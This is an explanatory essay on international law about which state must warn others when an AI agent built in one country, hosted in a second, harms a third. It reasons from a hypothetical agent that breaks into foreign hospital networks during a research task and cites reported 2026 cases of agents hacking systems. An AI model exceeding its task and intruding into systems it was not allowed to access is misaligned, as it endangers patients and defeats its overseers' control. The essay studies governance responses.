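# Which state must notify when an AI system's developer, host and victims are in different countries

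## The states involved in a cross-border AI incident

When a disease, a nuclear accident or a cyberattack is about to cross a border, the government that learns of it can warn the others, and for some hazards a treaty requires it to. It is harder to decide which government should give the warning about an AI incident, because a company can build a model in one country, run it on computers in a second and cause harm in a third. Each of the three governments can then say that another should have given the warning.

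In a hypothetical case, a company based in State A builds an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. The company runs the agent on rented servers in State B. During a research task one night, the agent finds a weakness in a piece of scheduling software, uses it to get into a network that links hospitals in State C, and changes settings there. By morning, a dozen hospitals have lost their booking and laboratory systems and are turning ambulances away. The hospitals' technicians can see that something broke, and staff at the data centre in State B can see a lot of outgoing traffic. The company's engineers in State A could see what the agent did if they read its logs. Such a case is plausible, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public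 health insurer in June 2026.

### Four roles, and how they multiply

State A is the *developer state*, which has jurisdiction over the company that built the model. It is usually the state where the company is headquartered or legally registered. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules for a person, thing or place. State B is the *host state*, where the servers running the model are located. State C, where the victims are, is an *affected state*. That term also covers states where harm is likely but has not happened yet, which a warning can help most.

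The *operator state* is the state with jurisdiction over whoever was running or testing the model at the time, if that was not the developer. In this case the company runs its own agent, so there is no separate operator state. If a customer in State D had set the agent its task, State D would be the operator state. Developers and operators do differ in practice. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory.

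One country can fill several of these roles. If the company had used servers at home, State A would have been both the developer state and the host state. If some of the hospitals had been in State A, it would also have been an affected state, and its officials would have had their own reasons to investigate quickly.

More often the list of countries grows. If the company signed the server contract through a subsidiary in State E, the authorities there can demand the subsidiary's records. If the cloud provider moved part of the night's work to a second data centre in State F to balance its load, there are two host states, and the company may not know about the second. Some governments also claim authority over companies headquartered elsewhere. *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a paper from January 2026, points to the burden that the EU AI Act places on foreign companies by applying beyond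 the EU. If State A's company falls under the Act, it answers to regulators both at home and in Europe, so "the state with jurisdiction over the company" no longer identifies a single state.

Models that anyone can download further weaken the connection between the developer's state and an incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) counts an AI harm as cross-border when its impacts, scale or causes extend beyond one state, and gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives out wrong health information, the firm's liability at home is relatively clear, while the American company's remains unsettled. Tran is writing about compensation, but the same supply chain also complicates notification. Once the firm runs the model on its own machines, the American company may never see its logs, so the developer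 state may have no information to pass on.

### Reports and notifications

A *report* is what a company tells a government or a victim about the incident. A *notification* is a warning from one government to another, or to an international body. The company in State A might report to its own regulator, and State A's government might then notify State C. The company might also report directly to the hospitals in State C, so people there could hear about the incident even if no government has notified theirs.

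A direct report from the company to the hospitals can be the fastest warning available, and it would be odd to discourage it. But it reaches only whoever opens the email and contains only what the company chose to include, and the hospitals cannot compel a foreign company to answer further questions. State A's government can compel answers, or can legislate to get that power. It can also reach officials in State C's government who can alert every hospital in the country.

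A government can owe other states a notification but have no legal means of learning about the incident, because notification usually depends on a report, and in many places nobody has to make one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. Where duties do exist, each requires a single actor to report on what it controls, whether that is a provider reporting on its model, a deployer on its deployment or a public body on itself. In the United States, according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents in which their agents break out of control. California has such a law for the most serious events, but it directs most reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.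 That office does not conduct foreign policy, so the information would have to pass through at least one other office before reaching another country.

### The parts of a duty to notify

A notification rule has to specify which state must notify whom, how much that state must know before the duty applies, how soon it must give notice, and what the notice must contain. If the rule leaves any of these open, a reluctant government can use that to avoid notifying.

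The notification could go to State C alone, to every state whose hospitals use the same scheduling software, or to an international body that passes the warning on. A duty to notify only states that have already been harmed would leave out those that could still fix the software in time.

The level of knowledge that should trigger notification is harder to set, because it partly determines who can comply. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of criteria for international escalation on ten real and structured AI incidents. They identified a class of incident in which the developer sees the triggering event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but cannot see the harm, which happens outside its systems. They argue for escalating before anyone has confirmed harm when three conditions hold together: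 the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path of the risk and the resulting harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, under which even a single case of smallpox or SARS triggers notification.

The event that triggers the duty to notify affects which government can notify first. If the trigger is a model's behavior, that is probably the developer's or the operator's government. If the duty begins only once harm is confirmed, it is probably State C's, though State C is the one that needed the warning.

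*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines that existing laws set for companies to report incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. If State A's own deadline to notify starts only when the company's report arrives, State C has to wait through both periods.

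Sidhu and colleagues discuss a proposal that incident reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. No government in the invented case could provide all of this on the first morning. At that stage, State C needs to know only which systems the agent reached, how it got in, whether it is still running and whom to call. A duty to send a complete report would conflict with a duty to send it quickly, unless the rule lets a government send what it has and add the rest later.

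### The company, the computers or the territory

The law must assign the duty to notify based on some connection between a state and the incident. Three connections are plausible.

If the duty to notify follows jurisdiction over the company, it would fall on State A, or on State D if a customer there was running the agent. If it follows jurisdiction over the computers, it would fall on State B, and also on State F if the second data centre took part. Territory is the most ambiguous of the three criteria, because servers are on a state's territory too. If territory means the place where the harm appears, State C would have to warn its neighbours, whose hospitals may be affected next, and States A and B, which may not yet know that anything has gone wrong.

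In the law on cross-border harm, the *state of origin* is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the harmful activity takes place. For a chemical plant on a river, that is normally one country, because the owner, the machinery and the leak are all there. But the agent ran on machines in State B at the direction of a company in State A, so either state, or both, could be the state of origin.

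The choice of which state must notify should depend on what each government would know and could do. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an AI incident can be scattered over partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and applications, so that no single actor sees all of them. Automated monitoring doesn't catch everything either. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, mention state-run influence campaigns that left no trace in any developer's systems and came to light only through national intelligence work and investigative journalism. The table compares what each government would know and could do in the invented case, with State D added for the version in which a customer runs the agent.

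| State | What it is likely to know | What it can control | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | What the agent did, if the company still has access to the logs, reads them and reports; little about the harm | The company: it can demand records and order a halt | The company's business and secrets; its own standing |
| B (host) | Unusual traffic and the name on the rental account; probably not what the model was doing | The servers: it can order a shutdown or seize them | Its data-centre trade |
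| C (affected) | The harm, at once; not the cause | Its own networks | Patients' lives and hospital services |
| D (operator, if separate) | The task the customer set, if the customer reports | The customer | The customer's business; its own standing |

State C has by far the most to lose, but its only control over the agent is to disconnect its own hospitals. The governments that could find out the cause, or stop the agent at its source, have commercial reasons to keep quiet for a while. States that build no advanced models are likely to be in State C's position more often than in State A's. A commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch on the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance argues that AI governance also concerns countries whose hospitals, schools and economies the models will reshape, and that the UN is where those countries have a seat.

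### The state of the law in December 2026

No treaty in force as of December 2026 appears to specify which state must notify the others of an AI incident. The most likely place to find such a rule is the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body separate from the EU. But the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and even in force it is not an incident-warning treaty of the kind that exists for nuclear accidents. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven other states signed it on 5 September 2024. According to LexBlog, it enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

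The United States and China have addressed AI incidents more directly, but with less legal force. In late September 2026 both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the announcements do not specify which government must use the channel or when. The summit that produced them ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

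Working out which state must notify therefore requires several kinds of evidence. Court judgments and UN legal texts establish what warnings states already owe one another, whatever the technology, and when a private company's conduct counts as the state's own. Treaties on other hazards show which state the negotiators chose when they had to choose one, and past emergencies show whether governments in that position actually gave the warning. Company reporting laws indicate which governments will hear of an AI incident at all, and how soon. The AI incidents of 2026 show who told whom when hardly any rules applied. Agreements between governments show how much states have so far been willing to promise. Proposals written for AI are not binding, but their drafters have had to face the choice between State A, State B and State C directly.

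## Court judgments and UN texts on the duty to warn other states

If States A and B both kept quiet about the hospital attack, State C could not point to an AI treaty that either had broken. It would have to rely on general international law, the rules that bind states whatever the technology. The best evidence of those rules is a few judgments by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states. Texts drafted by UN expert bodies carry less authority. They are not binding by themselves, but governments and judges often treat them as a guide to the law.

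### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Corfu and the Albanian coast. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and found no mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* hit another while towing it. According to the ICJ's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the explosions killed 45 officers and sailors and wounded 42. Three weeks later a British sweep of the channel found 22 moored mines.

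Nobody ever proved who laid the mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, and Britain hardly pressed the claim that Albania had laid them. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had done so with Albania's connivance. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the ICJ found that theory unproved too. It still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because it concluded that Albania had known about the minefield and warned no one.

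Most of the argument was about that knowledge. The judges refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. Control over the waters did not by itself make Albania responsible, and it did not shift the burden of proof. But a state in Albania's position cannot simply plead ignorance, and up to a point it may have to explain what it did to find out. Because a victim usually cannot investigate inside another state, the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

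Some of the evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. It had been watching the strait closely, and in May 1946 a coastal battery fired towards British cruisers. After the November sweep it protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and it opened no investigation, although Greece had appointed a commission of inquiry at once. The rest of the evidence was geographical. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Court-appointed experts went to the site and ran a blacked-out motor vessel past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers at the post saw and heard it clearly.

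The judges found that Albania knew about the minefield, and held that it should therefore have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching warships of the immediate danger. They based this duty on elementary considerations of humanity, on the freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. They did not rely on the 1907 Hague Convention on mines because it applied only in wartime.

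The judges also adjusted the duty to warn to the time available. If the mines had been laid only the night before, a general notice to the world's shipping might have been impossible. But a lookout reported the British ships at about 13:00, and the *Saumarez* hit a mine shortly before 15:00, so Albania had almost two hours to warn the ships and did not try.

Much of this applies to the hospital case. Albania had a duty to warn because it knew of the mines in its waters, regardless of who had laid them. That reasoning points to State B, where the servers are. The general notice to shipping resembles a notice to every state whose hospitals use the vulnerable scheduling software, and the warning to the warships resembles a telephone call to State C. A government that has no time to issue a general notice can still call the state in danger.

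The analogy is weakest on knowledge. A stream of outgoing data is much harder to interpret than a ship laying mines 500 metres offshore, and State B may not know that anything is wrong. State A's company has the logs, but the judges based the duty to warn on territory and did not have to decide what a state owes when its only link to the danger is authority over the people who caused it. Yugoslavia was not a party to the case, so the court did not rule on what it would have owed.

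Another reason for some caution is that the two sides did not argue about whether the duty existed. Albania's own counsel conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to give a warning, so the dispute was over whether it knew. Still, the ICJ has continued to rely on the judgment, and it quoted the sentence about territory again in 2010 and 2015.

### Due diligence on two shared rivers

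The later cases deal with *due diligence*, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from seriously harming other states. Because this is a duty of conduct, a state can comply with it even if the harm still occurs. If it fails to take reasonable steps, it can be in breach even when a private company caused the damage. Whether the company's conduct counts as the state's own is a separate question.

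In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained to the ICJ that Uruguay had approved two large mills on the river the countries share. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission before authorising such works. Uruguay issued environmental permits in 2003 and 2005 without doing so. The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to co-operate but not its substantive duties to protect the river. Payne (2010) notes that Uruguay's obligation to notify came from the treaty. The ruling therefore doesn't prove that states without such a treaty owe each other the same duty.

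Uruguay argued that the river commission already knew about the mills because the companies' own representatives had described the plans, in one case as early as July 2002. The judges rejected this defence because information from the companies could not replace what the state itself had to provide. They were interpreting one treaty, but their reasoning would apply equally well to a general duty. It bears directly on AI because, if State A's company emailed the hospitals, State A would still not have notified State C's government.

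The judgment contributed to general law by connecting prevention with Corfu Channel. It held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to another state's environment. This goes further than the 1949 formula because it covers places outside a state's borders. But the duty is still defined by areas, not companies, so State C would have to argue that authority over the people running an activity matters as much as authority over the place where they are.

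Five years later the court worked out when notification is due under general law. Costa Rica had complained about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan River, which runs along their border, and Nicaragua about a road that Costa Rica had built beside it. The ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* sets out a sequence:

1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm across the border.
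2. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify the states that may suffer and consult them in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

Costa Rica and Nicaragua both accepted that general international law includes a duty to notify and consult, apart from any treaty. Nicaragua's dredging had not breached this duty. Experts for both sides agreed that the programme would not significantly affect the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River, so Nicaragua did not have to assess the impact or notify Costa Rica. In *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the ICJ found that Costa Rica had violated its duty to carry out an impact assessment for its road, so it saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua.

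Under this sequence, a state that never assesses a risk never reaches the step where it must notify its neighbours. It is in breach for failing to assess, but the neighbour gets no ruling on the failure to notify. A government that has never examined the AI agents running under its authority could be in much the same position.

Scholars also disagree about whether a failure to notify is itself a breach. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, describes the ICJ's case law as less than straightforward on whether a state can violate procedural duties independently of the duty to prevent harm. If the duty to notify is independent, State A would breach it by hiding a near miss, but if silence is only evidence of carelessness, State A would owe nothing as long as no harm followed.

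The river cases concern planned projects such as dredging, where a government has months to write to its neighbour. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital network, nobody has planned it and there is no such time to give notice. In an emergency, the river cases mainly support the argument that a state required to warn its neighbours of possible harm should also have to warn them of harm already under way, because the danger is more certain and immediate. Corfu Channel supports the same argument, but the explicit rule on emergencies comes from a text that no court issued.

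### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain 19 articles with an explanation of each. They are written like a treaty but have never become one. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). Pemmaraju was the special rapporteur, the member who led the drafting, when the Commission finished the text.

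Article 1 limits the articles to lawful activities "which involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". Under Article 2, such a risk can be either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. Harm means harm to people, property or the environment, so injured patients count. "Significant" harm has to be more than detectable but need not be serious. The Commission considered attaching a list of dangerous activities but decided against it, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make it outdated.

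In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" at its disposal, and to give them all relevant and available information. In the commentary, "without delay" means immediately upon learning of the emergency. Because the state must give only the information that is available, the first notice need not be complete.

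Secrecy gives a state only a limited excuse for not warning others. Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would expose industrial secrets, and an AI company would invoke the second ground. But the Commission described this as a narrow exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13, which cover planned activities, routine exchanges and information for the public, and did not mention Article 17. Even where the exception applies, the state of origin must still provide as much information as it can, including a general description of the risk. State A could keep the model's inner workings secret and still tell State C which software the agent had exploited.

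State A has a better defence if it argues that the risk was not foreseeable. Article 17 covers only emergencies arising from activities within the scope of the articles, so the activity must have carried a risk before the emergency. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time, regardless of what the company believed. A few years ago State A could have argued that nobody expected a research agent to break into a hospital, but that argument has been much harder to make since the Medicare breach of June 2026.

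### Why both A and B can be states of origin

Under Article 2, a state is a state of origin if it has any one of three links to the activity (territory, jurisdiction or control).

State B qualifies through territory, because the agent ran on servers there and the Commission treated territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. The commentary makes an exception when a foreign ship exercising its right of innocent passage causes the harm. The ship's flag state must then comply with the articles instead of the coastal state, because international law limits what the coastal state may do to such a ship. This exception does not extend by analogy to State B, even if the agent belonged to foreigners who were only passing through, because State B faces no comparable limit on its power over a data centre on its own soil.

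The duty to notify could fall on State A for two reasons. First, the company's engineers configured the agent, started the run and could have stopped it, all from offices in State A, and their work is naturally seen as part of the activity. Second, State A has jurisdiction over the company even if the whole activity took place on the servers. The commentary extends "jurisdiction" to activities abroad over which international law authorises a state to exercise its authority, and states commonly regulate what their own companies do in other countries. The same reasoning would apply to State D if a customer there had set the agent its task.

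The Commission used "control" for states that exercise power in fact without any legal right to it, and its example was South Africa's illegal administration of Namibia. It did not mean a company's power over its model or State A's power over the company, so State C's lawyers would do better not to rely on the term.

State A's best reply is that State B alone has the duty, because under another passage in the commentary the state with territorial jurisdiction prevails where jurisdictions compete. A few paragraphs later, however, the Commission wrote that when several states have jurisdiction at once, they must comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly". It did not explain how the two passages fit together. A sensible reading is that territorial jurisdiction prevails when the states' orders conflict, for instance when A orders the servers to stay on and B orders them off. Warnings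 do not conflict in this way, since State A can warn State C without interfering with anything State B is entitled to do. On that reading, both states must notify State C, and one state's failure to do so does not excuse the other's.

The Commission had already argued about host states that know little of what a foreign company is doing. Pemmaraju describes a dispute in the 1980s whose participants had in mind the Bhopal disaster, in which gas escaped from a plant in India controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries objected to bearing responsibility for dangers they had neither the control nor the knowledge to manage. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then the special rapporteur, proposed that a state should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. He later proposed presuming that knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, but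 this did not satisfy the developing countries either.

Article 17 as adopted contains no such condition. But a duty to notify immediately upon learning of an emergency cannot begin until the government learns of it, which gives State B some of the protection the developing countries wanted.

A government that never asks its AI companies anything will rarely learn of an emergency, and may find that ignorance convenient. The articles partly address this problem, because due diligence includes reasonable efforts by a state to inform itself. The Commission also cited the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. The tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same logic, a government that hosts or licenses powerful agents could not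 use the lack of a law requiring companies to report as an excuse for ever. How soon it would have to pass one is open to argument, and the Commission expected more of rich states than of poor ones.

State C has no duty under Article 17 unless harm starts to spread from its own networks, which may make it a state of origin too. Uninvolved states have no such duty either. If another country's intelligence service noticed the attack, the commentary would encourage that country to help but not oblige it to.

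### Whether software has physical consequences

All of this assumes that the articles cover software, which the words "physical consequences" make doubtful. The commentary on Article 1 requires that the activity have a physical quality and that the consequences flow from that quality. Poison from a chemical plant easily meets this test. An agent that changes settings in a hospital's booking system may not, because it sends information, which does damage through the way another computer interprets it.

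Computing is physical, in that electrical signals leave State B, magnetic or electronic states change on machines in State C, and ambulances drive elsewhere. This is a common answer, but it is too broad, because it would also cover a central bank's decision to devalue its currency. That decision also travels through cables and ends up hurting people, and the Commission plainly meant to leave it out.

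The purpose of the phrase is a better guide. The Commission explained that it wanted to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar state policies to keep the subject manageable. Breaking into a hospital network is not that kind of policy, so this purpose gives no reason to exclude it.

In a June 2001 version of the commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) required a consequence that arises "in response to a natural law" and "not from an intervening policy decision". The final text omits both phrases. If they had stayed, State A could have argued that a program's instructions are not a law of nature. The deletion is only weak evidence against that argument, though, because the final text gives no reason for it and still requires a physical quality.

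The Commission's commentary gives the example of stockpiled weapons. Stockpiling does not entail that anyone will use the weapons in a war, but it does entail a risk that they will explode by accident. Incidents involving AI models can be sorted in the same way. A customer deliberately directing a model to attack a hospital resembles the use of the weapons, which the articles do not cover. An agent breaking into the hospital on its own during an ordinary research task is closer to the accidental explosion. The comparison is imperfect, because explosives go off through chemistry and the agent acted through code, but it suggests that the articles are better suited to an agent that went wrong than to a deliberate cyberattack.

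State C has a reasonable case if the intrusion stops equipment or injures patients. Its case would be much weaker if the agent had only copied records, and weaker still for an online influence campaign, where the harm depends on what people choose to believe. If a court rejected all of these arguments, State C could still rely on the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which does not require physical consequences, because Article 18 preserves any obligations states have under other rules.

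### Due diligence in cyberspace

Governments have discussed for years how the Corfu principle applies to computers, mostly with hackers in mind. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts from 20 countries agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information and communications technology. The norm closely follows the wording of the 1949 judgment, except that it uses "should" instead of stating an obligation.

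In 2021 a second group, with experts from 25 countries, explained the norm to mean that a state should take reasonable and feasible steps when it learns that such an act is coming from or passing through its territory. The experts did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. They also recommended that the affected state notify the state the activity is coming from, which reverses the direction of the warning in Corfu Channel. This makes sense for ordinary hacking, because the victim often notices first and needs the other government to act. In the hospital case, State C would notify State B, although State C knows least about the cause.

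The norm also fits AI accidents poorly because it covers internationally wrongful acts, which, strictly speaking, only a state can commit. The 2021 report refers loosely to non-state actors committing them too, but a malfunction in a private company's agent may be neither a state's act nor anyone's deliberate act. State B could argue that the norm does not apply because what happened on its territory was an accident.

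The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of legal experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, goes further and treats due diligence as binding law. It says a state must not allow its territory, or computer infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The manual does not require physical damage, which largely removes the problem with the 2001 articles. A dozen hospitals turning away ambulances would probably be serious enough. The manual also says a state can breach the duty if it should have known of the operation, even if it did not.

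The *Manual* also covers transit states, whose cables or routers only carry the data from B to C. It concludes that a transit state has the duty too if it knows of the operation and can take feasible measures to end it, but it expects this to be rare in practice. A transit state usually sees fragments of traffic that it can't interpret, and if it blocks one route, the data will probably take another.

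Both texts are mainly about stopping an operation, and neither gives the host state a rule like Article 17. State C could still argue that they also require a warning. A host state that must do what is feasible can nearly always make a telephone call, even when it can't identify the right server to switch off. In Corfu Channel the judges derived a duty to warn from the same principle about territory. The argument seems sound, but it helps only against a government that accepts the principle as law.

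States disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan have published statements treating it as one, and the African Union did the same in a common position in 2024. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice, or the acceptance of that practice as law, needed to support a general obligation of due diligence. The United Kingdom took a similar view, pointing out that states had called the 2015 UN norm non-binding. Israel and New Zealand have also expressed doubts.

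Supporters can reply that computers need no special rule, because Corfu Channel states a general principle and general principles cover new tools unless states agree otherwise. Sceptics answer that a rule about mines in a narrow strait gives governments very little guidance on billions of data packets, and that states chose the word "voluntary" on purpose. The split matters more for AI than the number of countries on each side suggests, because the United States is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is therefore the most likely developer state, and it is also the most prominent government to deny that it owes due diligence in cyberspace.

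### Using old rules for a new technology

Judges apply principles to situations that earlier judges never considered. In 2015 the ICJ extended a requirement it had stated for industrial projects to any proposed activity that risks significant harm across a border. State C can reasonably expect a court to start from Corfu Channel and ask what State B knew, even though that case concerned naval mines rather than an AI system.

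However, a precedent or an expert text can't show that states have accepted a particular rule for AI. Customary international law is unwritten and depends on what states generally do and whether they do it because they believe the law requires it. There have been too few serious AI incidents for much of a pattern to form. A general principle also can't supply working details, such as a deadline in hours, an office that answers calls at night, or a rule on whether state A or state B should call first. Negotiators have had to write those details into treaties on particular hazards.

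State C might also never get a hearing. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Britain and Albania did so by special agreement in 1948, but State A could refuse to.

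## Whether a state is responsible for a private laboratory's incident

If State A did let the ICJ hear State C's complaint, State C's lawyers could argue that the attack on the hospitals was State A's own act, as it would be if State A's intelligence service had carried it out. Or they could accept that it was a private company's act and argue that State A did wrong by failing to regulate the company, stop the agent or warn anyone. The first argument would nearly always fail, but the second, which covers a failure to notify, has a much better chance.

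### Attribution and breach

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are separate from its articles on prevention, set out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Under Article 2, the conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that international law treats it as the state's own, and it must breach one of the state's obligations. Omissions count as conduct, so a government can commit a wrongful act by keeping quiet.

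Like the articles on prevention, this text is not a treaty, but it carries more weight in court. The ICJ has treated its main rules on attribution as customary law.

The International Law Commission confined the articles to secondary rules, which set out the general conditions under which a state is responsible for a breach and what it then owes. It deliberately left out the obligations themselves, which it called primary rules. The articles therefore do not require State A to notify anyone. That duty has to come from another source, such as Corfu Channel or a treaty, and the articles then help determine whether State A breached it.

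Under the basic rule of attribution, a state is not responsible for private conduct as such. The Commission noted that the law could in theory attribute to a state all conduct by people and companies linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. International law avoids this, partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. State A therefore has jurisdiction over the AI company because the company is headquartered there, but that is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to State A.

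### When private conduct becomes the state's

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own conduct. Organs include ministries, courts, parliaments and police forces, at every level down to local government, and any other body that the state's own law treats as an organ. In rare cases, a group with no official status can count as an organ if it depends completely on the state. A company with its own investors and customers is far from completely dependent on the state.

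Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards prisoners. Only what they do in that capacity is attributable to the state, which for a railway company with police powers would include arrests but not ticket sales. Training a model or running a research agent is not an exercise of governmental authority, even if the company needs a licence for it. If State A let the company's agent decide visa applications, those decisions could be State A's acts, but the research run that reached the hospitals still would not be.

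Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ had already decided what "control" requires. The United States had financed, trained, supplied and organised the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The court held that this was not enough to make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

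The court applied the same test in the 2007 Bosnian Genocide case, which concerned the massacre of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serb army money and supplies, but the judges required instructions or effective control for each operation and found neither at Srebrenica. They also rejected a looser test of "overall control", which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had used in 1999. Critics say the strict test lets a state support a violent group heavily and escape responsibility for what the group does. That objection is serious in war, but even the looser test requires a state to help organise or plan a group's activities, which few governments do for an AI company.

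Article 8 is therefore hard to use against State A. A government can influence a laboratory through research grants, cheap electricity, export licences and safety rules, but none of these amounts to directing the agent's attack, which the company itself did not intend.

The last route is Article 11, under which a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not regard the militants' attack on 4 November 1979 as Iran's act, but the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States met Iran's demands. Approval alone is not usually enough, so State A would not adopt the hospital attack by defending its company in a press conference. State A might adopt the attack if its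 intelligence service learned that the agent had access to State C's network and chose to keep the agent there.

State A would not adopt the attack by warning State C about it either. Telling another government what a company's agent has done is different from claiming the act as the state's own, though officials may worry that a notification will look like an admission.

### The state's own failure to act

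In the Bosnian Genocide judgment, the court also found that Serbia had breached its separate obligation to prevent genocide, although it had not committed the genocide itself. Serbia had unusual influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and knew of a serious risk, but it did not show that it had tried to avert the killings. Similarly, in the first days of the embassy crisis, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy even though it had not carried out the seizure.

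State C could use the same approach and argue that State A's officials had breached the duty of due diligence. The private company's conduct would be part of the facts, but the wrongful act would be the officials' failure.

In the genocide ruling, Serbia's duty to prevent depended on its capacity to influence people outside its territory, not on where the killings happened. State A has a similar link to an agent running on State B's servers. But State C could not rely too heavily on the ruling, because the judges were interpreting the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to lay down a general rule for every duty to prevent.

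Attribution is still required in these cases, but it is easy to establish because the conduct in question is the silence or inaction of officials, who belong to state organs. As in Corfu Channel, it matters little who caused the danger. In the Nicaragua case, people working for the United States had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports, and the court found the United States in breach for failing to make the minefields known. A duty to notify therefore does not depend on attributing the incident itself to the state, so State A can owe State C a warning about something that a private company did.

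Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, including those of a territorial unit such as an American state. If California's Office of Emergency Services received a report about an agent in foreign hospitals and did not pass it on, the United States could not defend itself by saying that the federal government never saw it. It could still argue about when the country as a whole "knew", since the articles attribute conduct but contain no rule on how one office's knowledge counts for another. Under Article 3, conduct that is lawful under domestic law can still be wrongful under international law, so State A could not excuse a wrongful silence by citing a statute that forbade its regulator to share company secrets.

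The choice of accusation affects what State A would owe. If the attack were attributable and unlawful, State A would have to make good the injury the attack caused. If State A only failed to warn, State C would have to show what a warning would have prevented. Albania had to pay Britain £843,947 because a warning would have kept the ships out of the minefield. Serbia paid no compensation for failing to prevent the genocide because the judges were not sure enough that Serbia could have stopped it. In the hospital case, State A might owe nothing for damage done in the first hour but a great deal for damage done in the tenth.

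### Should due diligence be a general rule of responsibility?

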